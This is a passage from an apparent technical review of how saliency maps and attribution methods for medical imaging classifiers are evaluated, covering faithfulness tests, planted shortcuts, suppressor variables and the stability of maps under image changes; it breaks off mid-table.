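Gradient attention rollout weights the attention in each layer by its gradient for the chosen class. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. With black patches, the best method barely beat the random order, and their confidence intervals overlapped, but with attention masking the gap between them was wide.

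Nearly all of the difference came from the random order, whose score rose from 0.355 to 0.512, while the best score hardly changed. With three classes, a model that ignored the scan would score one third on average. The black patches seem to have lowered the model's score to near that level almost at once, wherever they were placed. Their brightness was outside the range of any test scan, which probably added to the effect. A developer who tested only with black patches would have concluded that none of these maps was much better than chance.

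The ranking also changed with the removal method. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better with attention masking. Gradient attention rollout was narrowly first with black patches, and Grad-CAM with white ones. Under attention masking, the two tied on the full deletion test, gradient attention rollout led over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM led on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). The gaps between these two methods are well within the uncertainty, so the study supports both over the rest but doesn't establish which of them is better.

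Part of their lead comes from producing a map for a specific class, which plain attention rollout does not do. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.413 for attention rollout. A fair comparison therefore has to evaluate class-specific maps separately from maps that are not class-specific.

The model was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues reply, correctly, that a map should be faithful to a weak model too, but the methods may rank differently on a model good enough to use. The electrocardiogram study by Arends and colleagues also used only one kind of disturbance, applied to the highest-scoring data points, so its ranking of methods may depend on that choice.

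### Heatmaps from vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, and software often displays their attention weights as a heatmap to explain the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, audited such heatmaps for chest X-rays along three axes:

- **Overlap with boxes.** On 637 films, they compared the attention inside radiologists' boxes with the attention inside boxes that they had shifted or placed at random.
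- **Saliency inside outlines.** On 643 cases from CheXlocalize, they measured how much of each map fell within the radiologists' outlines, and compared this with shuffled maps.
- **Measured effect.** They covered one patch of the film at a time with grey, recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell, and correlated the result with the attention on each patch.

On the first axis, the medical model MedGemma had less attention in the true boxes (0.037) than in boxes placed far away (0.052). These are the correlations on the third:

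| Model | Correlation of attention with measured effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model | +0.137 |

LLaVA-RAD is the exception, but not an encouraging one, because it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. Covering a patch of the image therefore had almost no effect that the model's attention could match.

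The negative correlations are all statistically significant but weak, and on a second collection of films the three versions of MedGemma had slightly positive correlations, between +0.053 and +0.061. The evidence therefore suggests that attention doesn't track the regions these models rely on, not that it reliably favours other regions. The grey patches are open to the usual objection, although Sadanandan and Behzadan report that no filler they tried produced a positive correlation. For the original MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes contained 14.8% of the measured effect but only 8.7% of the attention, so a clinician who judged the model by its heatmap would have underestimated how much it relied on the abnormality.

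#### Whether ordinary classifiers pass

As positive controls, Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, explained by Grad-CAM. They state that both pass the same protocol, which would show that the other models' heatmaps are at fault rather than the tests. But their figures for one of the two, a DenseNet, don't separate it so clearly from the other models.

| | DenseNet, said to pass | Vision-language models, said to fail |
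|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the outline | 37.5% | up to 51% |
| Share of saliency inside the outline | 0.209 | up to 0.214 |
| Gain over random order on insertion | 0.024 | no more than 0.024 |

The paper treats it as a weakness of the vision-language models that none of their maps put more than 22% of the saliency inside the outlines, but the DenseNet's maps didn't either. It also states that the classifiers beat shuffled maps by a larger margin than the vision-language models did, but the DenseNet's hit rate was 12.5 percentage points above that of shuffled maps, while the hit rate of one method applied to a fine-tuned MedGemma was 17.1 points above. The DenseNet's highly significant results show that its maps were better than shuffled or random ones, but not that they were much better.

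More seriously, the paper does not report the correlation between saliency and measured effect for either classifier. The case against the vision-language models rests mainly on this correlation, so its main test lacks a positive control. Most of the 256 patches on a film probably have almost no effect on the answer, so their ranking by effect is largely noise, and even a good map might get a low correlation. Running the same test on the classifiers would show how high a score a reasonable map can reach. Until then, the audit gives good reason not to trust attention heatmaps from the vision-language models, but no reason to trust Grad-CAM maps from ordinary classifiers.

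One of its experiments uses no heatmaps. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays, by covering the region a radiologist had boxed and comparing the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On one collection of films the difference was 0.038, which could be chance. On another it was 0.568 when the regions were covered with grey and 0.692 when they were blurred. An auditor who already knows which region to worry about can use this simpler test on any model.

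### Training for better-placed maps

If maps fall in the wrong place, a developer can train the network to produce better ones. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested one such technique on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. The training rewarded the network for correct answers and for producing a Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice that matched the original slice's map, flipped or cropped the same way. It did not use the tumour outlines.

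| | Ordinary training | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved for all three tumour types, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that studies should report localization and faithfulness separately. They used one dataset and one random seed, and the changes in the insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the variation between groups of patients.

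The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, which could have happened without any change in how faithful the maps were. If the added reward made the network more confident on partly covered images, both scores would rise regardless of the order in which regions were revealed or removed. Scores for a random order on each network would help settle this, but the study doesn't report them.

The pituitary tumours show why the missing comparison matters. With ordinary training, the network classified 94.9% of them correctly, though only 3.2% of the saliency lay inside the tumour. The deletion score was 0.07, which looks excellent. The maps may have been faithful, exposing a shortcut in which the network recognized these cases from something outside the tumour. This is plausible, because earlier work on the same dataset had predicted the tumour type from other parts of the slice. Alternatively,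 covering almost any part of the slice may have made the network stop predicting "pituitary", in which case the score could not be used to judge the maps.

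## Tests with a known correct explanation

It is hard to tell whether the pituitary maps exposed a shortcut, because nobody knows what evidence that network used. The same is true of almost every clinical model. Researchers cannot tell from a network's millions of weights why it made a prediction, and an expert's outline shows only where the disease is. They therefore build test cases in which they choose the evidence themselves. They simulate brain signals, add artificial lesions to scans of healthy people, or plant a shortcut in the training data, and then compare the saliency maps with the evidence they chose.

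### Planting a hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. One of their networks sorted children into age groups from X-rays of the hand, and its shortcut was a hospital tag. The construction has five steps:

1. Paste the tag onto the training X-rays of all children who have not reached puberty, and onto no others.
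2. Train a network on these X-rays.
3. Take X-rays without a tag that the network assigns to another age group, add the tag, and count how many switch to the pre-puberty group.
4. Prepare a second network for comparison, and confirm by the same count that the tag hardly affects it.
5. Compute maps for both networks, and compare them with a picture that marks only the tag.

The third step checks that the network uses the tag. If its prediction switches for 180 of 200 X-rays, the network has a "spurious score" of 0.90. The team required a score above 0.85 for a network that relies on the tag and below 0.1 for the comparison network. Without this check, a map that left the tag dark might be correct, because the network could have learned to read the bones instead. A network with a high score may still use other features, so a faithful map may also mark some bone.

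These are the results for the hand X-rays, measured by structural similarity:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses the tag: its map against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network ignores the tag: its map against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| X-ray has no tag: the two networks' maps against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

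The scores in the second row are nearly as high as those in the first, because the maps tended to highlight the tag even when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps resembled the tag more closely for the network that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). Mostly dark pictures resemble each other anyway, but that applies to both rows, so it doesn't explain why the gap between them is so small.

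### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The third row of the table represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at X-rays without one. No map can highlight a tag that isn't there. The Guided Backpropagation maps of the two networks were nearly the same, so they didn't reveal a problem. The other methods' maps differed between the two networks, but maps also differ between many pairs of sound networks, and a developer usually has only one network to look at. When the team used a blurred background as the shortcut, all the methods did poorly at revealing it, even to someone who knew what to look for.

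Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. For classifiers that did rely on one, the median ratings were:

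| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people somewhat more cautious, since those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a sound classifier a 4 and the faulty one a 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only the warned participants who saw concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Those scores come from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, so it cannot reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. The study used images of dogs and included no clinicians, and a radiologist might notice more on a chest X-ray.

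*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Other researchers try to automate the search for shortcuts. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), current methods look for images with outlying explanations or outlying representations inside the network. These methods could find a ruler in a few skin photographs, but a mark on every positive image might not stand out.

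### The COVID-19 radiographs

The best-known medical success for saliency maps is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of network that others had reported as highly accurate. Its 408 positive films came from an online collection of journal figures and web images, and its negative films came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly.

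On films from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The maps suggested why, since they sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that mark a film's left or right side, arrows drawn on the figures, and the edges of the film. The team also trained a generative network to redraw negative films as positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the borders.

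The strongest evidence came from editing the films. When the researchers replaced a side marker with one typical of the positive films, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the opposite swap lowered them. These swaps had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the film also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used how staff had positioned the patient. More recently, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) includes this kind of check in its audit, testing whether altering the regions its maps identify changes a fixed model's performance.

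DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, partly because testing on outside data can fail to reveal a shortcut. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative films in the Spanish data, so a network could use it there and still score well. Their case does not contradict the experiment with the hospital tag. Like the warned participants, the researchers had reason to suspect a problem, because they knew that the positive and negative films came from different places and had seen performance drop. They were also looking for objects that anyone could see.

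Less visible shortcuts need other tools. A heatmap would not clearly reveal a shortcut based on sharpness, for example, because sharpness has no specific location on the film. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If such a detector can separate the positive films from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. The detectors examine only the data, so they cannot show whether a given model uses the shortcut.

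### Watermarks that carry no information

Highlighted side markers would be weak evidence on their own, because a conspicuous object can receive high scores whatever the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on images with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, others with the watermark on half of each, and others with no watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut, as their area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.92 when the watermark was still more common on dogs, but 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals.

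The maps barely reflected this difference. For all three groups of networks, all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark received the most importance in the networks trained on images without watermarks. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than equally common on both animals, explained 2% or 3%.

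Some of the importance that the maps gave to the watermark may be faithful, because the watermark did affect the output of networks trained without it. Their performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when the team added watermarks to half of the test images. The study also ignored whether the importance scores were positive or negative, and it did not include Grad-CAM. Even so, a developer who saw a bright watermark on these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network had taken a shortcut. Clark and colleagues therefore want researchers to re-examine earlier successes, including a famous 2019 case in which maps highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

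### Suppressor variables

A network can also depend on a feature that contains no information about the disease. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose the disease raises blood pressure by 20 points and is equally common at 40 and at 80, and that healthy blood pressure rises by half a point per year of age. A model can then detect the disease perfectly with

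$$\text{score} = \text{pressure} - 0.5 \times \text{age} - 100$$

| Patient | Age | Pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| Ill | 40 | 140 | 20 |
| Healthy | 80 | 140 | 0 |
| Ill | 80 | 160 | 20 |

Age alone predicts nothing, but a pressure of 140 is ambiguous without it. The model therefore needs a weight on age.

For the ill 40-year-old, we can compute Integrated Gradients with the average patient (age 60, pressure 140, score 10) as the baseline. Her pressure equals the baseline's, so its attribution is 0. Her age has an attribution of $-0.5 \times (40-60) = 10$, which is the whole difference between her score and the baseline's. But her pressure is 20 points too high for her age, and age has no connection with the disease. A clinician who reads highlighting as a sign of disease would therefore wrongly conclude that her age is the warning sign and her blood pressure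 is irrelevant.

The weight on a suppressor can even exceed the weight on the real sign. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse two features whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only the first feature contains information about the class. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

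$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

When the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.9 and is twice as large in the first, the useless feature, or suppressor, gets 1.8 times the weight of the useful one, with the opposite sign. The paper proves that most of the methods it studied, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, give the suppressor some importance. An explanation that highlights the suppressor would also pass a deletion test, because removing the suppressor brings back the noise and the model makes more errors.

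An explanation that highlights age is faithful, since the model's output changes with age. Haufe and colleagues use a stricter criterion: a method should highlight only features that are statistically associated with the disease. Their criterion suits a clinician looking for signs of disease or a researcher hoping to discover new ones, while an auditor needs faithfulness.

Meeting the stricter criterion requires both the model and patient data. For linear models, one method that meets it computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Across the four patients above, this covariance is 100 for blood pressure and 0 for age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method for more complex models. On brain scans with artificial lesions, it highlighted fewer regions than LIME, and those regions matched the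 lesions better.

In an image, the suppressor might be part of the background. For example, a network could use an empty corner of a chest X-ray to estimate the exposure, and then correct the brightness of the lungs. A faithful saliency map would highlight the corner, but a radiologist would probably mistake this for a shortcut and might reject a sound model.

### Simulated signals and artificial lesions

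Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, suits simulation because even experts often cannot find the relevant signal in a single recording. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) placed artificial sources at known points in a computer model of the head, calculated what 62 electrodes would record, and added noise. They then trained convolutional networks to recognize the type of brain response, its frequency, or the side of the brain it came from. They compared the maps from 12 attribution methods with the noise-free signal, and with maps from networks that had random weights or had been trained on random labels.

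In the task about the side of the brain, Grad-CAM and a variant called ScoreCAM matched the true signal best, followed by Grad-CAM++, FullGrad and LayerCAM. But the maps from ScoreCAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad were also the most similar to those from networks trained on random labels, which had learned nothing about the two sides. The measure of agreement, cosine similarity, may be partly responsible. It is 1 when two maps have the same proportions, and because a source in the brain reaches every electrode to some extent, even a completely flat map can score high. If the true strengths at three electrodes are 3, 2 and 1, a flat map scores 0.93.

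Explanations from Grad-CAM itself changed when the labels or weights were random, but the method was among the worst at locating a signal in time. The study recommended DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well in all three tasks. That recommendation now calls for caution because layer-wise relevance propagation was one of the methods that highlighted the uninformative watermarks in 2026.

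In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults. They made the lesions by blurring random noise and keeping the brighter blobs, which they sorted into round and irregular ones. Each scan received three to five blobs of one kind, and networks had to name the kind. Only the lesions differed systematically between the classes, so the networks' accuracy, mostly above 90%, shows that they used the lesions, but not that they used every one. One round blob is enough to give the answer, and a faithful map that marks only that blob would get a low score.

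Most methods found most, but usually not all, of the lesions when the team had retrained the network thoroughly. A preprint of the study, *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), reports that maps were generally better for more accurate networks. At equal accuracy, they were better for networks first trained on brain scans than for those first trained on everyday photographs. In the 2025 tests of PatternLocal, however, Integrated Gradients and several other gradient-based methods gave noisy maps that matched the artificial lesions only occasionally.

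Newer benchmarks are designed to include more realistic lesions. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) trained generative networks to draw lesions inside a chosen box and leave every other pixel unchanged. But the "pathological" training scans were healthy scans with added lesions made from smoothed noise, so the generated lesions imitate artificial ones. The team says that any clinical extension would need expert readers to judge the realism.

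### From planted signals to real disease

A good score on planted signals is weak evidence that an attribution method works on real disease, partly because the easiest lesions to plant are also the easiest to see. *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models* tested whether saliency maps highlight real lesions pasted into retinal photographs. Small haemorrhages and microaneurysms, which are dark red with clear edges, could be pasted convincingly, but tangled new blood vessels and soft exudates, which are pale and blurred, could not. If attribution methods favour conspicuous objects, a benchmark of sharp, dark spots will overstate how well they work on pale, blurred lesions.

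Real evidence is also rarely confined to one place. Pneumonia can affect both lungs, and a network may combine the haze it causes with the patient's position and the shape of the heart. Some evidence may be invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, even though experts could see no sign of it in the images. Researchers cannot plant such a signal at a known location, because nobody knows what it looks like.

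Most of these benchmarks also require training a special network, which may behave differently from the one a hospital buys. Adding the signal to the test films avoids this problem. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to add a disease to real chest films that show none, and records how an existing classifier's outputs change. If adding one disease also raises the score for another, the classifier may be relying on an association between them. Radiologists reviewed the edited films, and *RoentMod* excluded those they found unrealistic or that showed an unintended disease. It used saliency maps only as a follow-up check on what had driven the change in outputs. Lago and colleagues used fully synthetic mammograms for their evaluation framework and left applying it to clinical data for future work.

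A buyer learns more when a saliency method fails on a planted signal than when it succeeds. If the method can't distinguish a network that uses a bright tag from one that ignores it, the buyer has little reason to trust it with a subtle shortcut. To make success more informative, a vendor could plant signals as faint as the real finding, add equally visible decoys that the network demonstrably ignores, and report how often the maps highlight each. If the maps highlighted 90% of the signals and 85% of the decoys, the test would mainly show that the method finds visible objects.

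## Stability when the image changes slightly

Two films of the same patient, taken minutes apart, are never identical, because the noise, exposure and patient's position vary slightly. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for how a saliency map should respond to such changes. The map should change when the model's prediction changes substantially, which they call sensitivity. They also require robustness, defined earlier as stability, which means that the map stays the same when the prediction and the content of the image do. Nielsen and colleagues ask for both, partly because a map that met both conditions could help reveal tampering with an image.

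A map needs both properties. The red square in the earlier example never moves, so it would stay over the stomach even if the prediction changed from "pneumothorax" to "normal".

It is not always fair to require a saliency map to change when the prediction changes. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so a correct gradient map stays the same even when the prediction changes a lot. But a clinician deciding whether to accept a prediction still needs maps that differ between different predictions.

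### Prediction-saliency correlation

Zhang and colleagues measure both conditions with the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC). They alter each film slightly, then record how far the prediction moved and how far the map moved. Both distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which compare two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M$:

$$JS(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

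The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In one example from the study, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, which is a divergence of 0.40. The PSC is the Pearson correlation between the two distances over all the films. Four altered films might give these distances for three invented attribution methods:

| | Change in prediction | Map A | Map B | Map C |
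|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Film 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Film 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Film 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| PSC | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A correlation near 1 means the maps change most on the films where the prediction changes most, and one near 0 means the two changes are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as high.

Map C also scores 1, although it hardly changes, because a correlation ignores the size of the changes. The divergence also fails to detect when a map becomes much fainter but keeps its shape, because it compares only shares of the total. The PSC therefore needs to be reported with a direct measure of how similar the maps are, such as the structural similarity index, which the study includes.

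### Seven methods on chest films

The team trained two convolutional networks to detect five findings on chest films and tested seven attribution methods on 202 further films. They looked for changes too small to notice that would break one condition or the other. In the sensitivity test, the altered films reversed the network's predictions while the maps stayed similar. In the stability test, the predictions stayed the same while the maps moved towards a square in the top right corner of the film. These are the averages for one of the networks, a DenseNet:

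| Method | Predictions reversed: similarity of maps | PSC | Predictions unchanged: similarity of maps | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
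| XRAI | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The paper's abstract gives the highest PSC as 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for stability (0.0 to 0.25). These are slightly below the highest values in the paper's tables. The other network did no better. The team reached similar conclusions with a third network on brain MRI scans.

In the sensitivity test, the networks' AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so they ranked almost every sick patient below the healthy ones. A radiologist looking only at the maps would have had little warning, though it is hard to judge how little because the maps of different patients also resemble each other. In the study by Arun and colleagues, XRAI's maps of different pneumothorax films had a similarity of 0.631, so a similarity of 0.78 for the same film does not mean that the map stayed exactly where it was.

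The same comparison makes the stability result look worse. XRAI's maps of the original and altered films had a similarity of 0.48, lower than the similarity between maps of different patients in the earlier study, though the networks and films were different. The similarity scores are better evidence here than the PSC because the predictions hardly changed in this test. With almost no variation in the predictions for the maps to correlate with, even a perfectly stable map could not have had a high PSC.

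Zhang and colleagues report that saliency maps from different methods can agree with each other on an altered image even when none of them is faithful to the model's prediction, so using several methods at once is not a safeguard.

#### A vendor's prototype

The team also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its design or weights. On the altered films, its average AUROC for four findings fell by 8.6%, while the similarity between its maps before and after the alteration stayed above 0.88. This shows that a vendor can't protect a model by keeping its details secret, but it is weaker evidence of insensitive maps than the results on the team's own networks. A fall of 8.6% suggests that many of the predictions changed little, and on those films a good map should not have changed either. A handful of example films provide stronger evidence, because the predicted probability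 changed a lot on them and the map did not.

#### Whether radiologists could see the changes

After practising on 150 labelled pairs of films, two radiologists tried to pick out the altered film in 270 pairs, each an original and its altered version. The radiologist with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right on 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years was right on 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot and that experience seems to help.

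Guessing would give about 135 correct pairs, or 50%. The experienced radiologist's score of 121 is within the range that guessing could produce, so it shows no sign that the radiologist saw the difference. The second radiologist's score of 63 is far too low for guessing. Reversing each of his answers would have made 76.7% of them correct, which suggests that he could often tell the two films apart but mistook the original for the altered one. Alternatively, the study may have counted "can't tell" as a wrong answer, though the paper describes no such option. The study therefore doesn't establish that the changes are invisible. In practice a radiologist has a harder task, because she sees one film with no original beside it.

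### Manipulation and ordinary variation

Zhang and colleagues define robustness in terms of random changes to the image, but they tested deliberate ones. Their results show that misleading maps exist very close to ordinary films, but not how often a scanner, file compression or a slightly turned patient would produce one. If researchers test only ordinary variation, a map that stays stable across a thousand noisy copies of a film may still fail on a copy that someone has altered on purpose. Only a proof of stability, called a certificate, could rule that out.

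For a clinician reading films that go straight from the scanner to the hospital's archive, ordinary image variation matters more than deliberate manipulation. Ordinary variation affects every patient, whereas a manipulator would need access to the files and a reason to alter them. Ordinary variation also matters more for a tool that locates lesions, which should mark the same nodule on a repeat film. The same is true when saliency maps are used to discover signs of disease, because a "sign" that moves when the hospital changes its scanner settings is probably produced by the scanner.

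Manipulation matters most when somebody gains from the explanation. A lender that has to justify its refusals might prefer a map that highlights harmless features to one that shows what its model used. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that organizations may exploit the instability of the explanations they provide. An auditor faces the same risk if the vendor supplies both the model and the test images, but she can reduce it by choosing the images herself.

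### Noise, dose and added marks

Studies that add noise to images report very different results, even for the same method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, reports that Grad-CAM's maps kept a correlation above 0.9 with the originals under mild noise. As the noise grew, the correlation fell along with the networks' confidence, which is roughly what both conditions together require. In *CF-CAM* (2025), Grad-CAM's similarity under noise was about 0.2, and its maps of lung images shifted and scattered. *CF-CAM* promotes a rival method, and it measured structural similarity, which can be much lower than correlation for the same pair of maps. A hospital could not tell from either figure how Grad-CAM would behave on images from its own scanner.

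Lago and colleagues simulated mammograms at several radiation doses, which would be unethical to try on patients, and also rotated the images. Their lesion detector's accuracy remained stable, but the similarity of its heatmaps fluctuated on all three measures they used. The dose changes are more relevant to clinical practice than the rotations, because one example turns the image by 50 degrees, much more than a patient's slight movement would.

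Adding marks to an image can also change which regions an explanation highlights. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) added a date or a hospital logo to retinal photographs and compared the regions that two models linked to concepts such as "lesion" or "vessel" before and after. The overlap ranged from 0.25 for vessels after the logo was added to 1.00 for lesions, depending on the model, concept and dataset, so an average would hide the failures.

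Stability also depends on the combination of attribution method and network. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how much the maps of chest films moved when further training changed the network's weights. They did not test changes to the image, but the same caution applies there. With LayerCAM, an Inception-type network had more stable maps than a DenseNet (an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++ the DenseNet's maps were more stable (0.690 against 0.643). A vendor who claims stability therefore has to name both the network and the method.

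### Rebuilt mammograms

Some imaging software compresses an image with a neural network and rebuilds it before analysis. Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, tested how this affects classifiers and their saliency maps. They used 520 mammogram crops, each showing one lesion, and kept the classifiers fixed, so any change had to come from the image. Two of the three networks they used to rebuild the images were autoencoders, which produced nearly perfect copies. The third, a diffusion model, partly redrew the lesion.

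| | Autoencoders | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the image to the original | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Change in AUROC, benign or malignant | −0.001 to +0.004 | −0.253 |
| Similarity of HiResCAM maps | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of Grad-CAM++ maps | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.53 |

With the diffusion model, the predictions and the saliency maps deteriorated together, as they should if the maps are sensitive. The autoencoders are more worrying, because the maps shifted noticeably while the classifier ranked the lesions about as well as before, so someone who checked only the AUROC would have approved the software.

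An unchanged AUROC does not mean that every prediction stayed the same, though. Between 10% and 16% of the individual verdicts flipped from benign to malignant or back, mostly in borderline cases, and on those crops the map had reason to change. The flips can't explain everything. With the better autoencoder, 88.8% of the verdicts held and the average similarity of the HiResCAM maps was 0.635. Even if the similarity had been zero on every crop that flipped, the average for the rest would be only

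$$\frac{0.635}{0.888}\approx 0.72$$

For Grad-CAM++, the same calculation gives 0.86, so flipped verdicts might account for much of the change in its maps. Bertrand and Cardei could settle this by reporting the similarity separately for crops whose verdict stayed the same. Their rebuilding networks also received the lesion's label, which may have helped preserve the AUROC. They did not test whole mammograms.

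### Repeat scans of the same people

Scanning a person twice introduces all the ordinary sources of variation at once. Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, using functional MRI, which records how activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Their model predicted scores on two cognitive tests. To explain a prediction, they removed the connections of each of seven brain networks in turn and recorded how the predicted score changed. This produced seven numbers per person instead of a heatmap, and they compared the rankings of those numbers.

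| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one scan | 0.95 |
| Two visits by the same person | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| Visits by two different people | 0.46 to 0.47 |

A developer who compared only the two halves of a scan would report nearly perfect stability. Between visits, much of the agreement came from a pattern everyone shared, and only about 0.15 of the correlation was specific to the person. Heatmaps of chest films may have the same problem, since most highlight the middle of the film. A stability score should therefore be compared with the similarity between different patients' maps.

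The study had 74 people with repeat scans, and half of the visits were more than two years apart. Many participants were old and some had dementia, so part of the change may reflect real changes in the participants. The model was also weak, explaining less than 10% of the variation in either test score. Scanning people twice on the same day, with a model good enough to use, would be a better test of stability.

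### An unstable map or an unstable model

As the imagined pneumothorax film showed, an abrupt change in a saliency map may accurately reflect an abrupt change in the model's behavior. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits patients on one feature. Two patients who differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches. The tree may then use entirely different features for each patient, in which case their explanations should differ too.

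On that film, the probability stayed at 0.95 after the brightening while the map moved from the drain to the word PORTABLE. Covering each object in turn shows whether the network or the attribution method is unstable:

| | Original film | Brightened film, if the network is unstable | Brightened film, if the method is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
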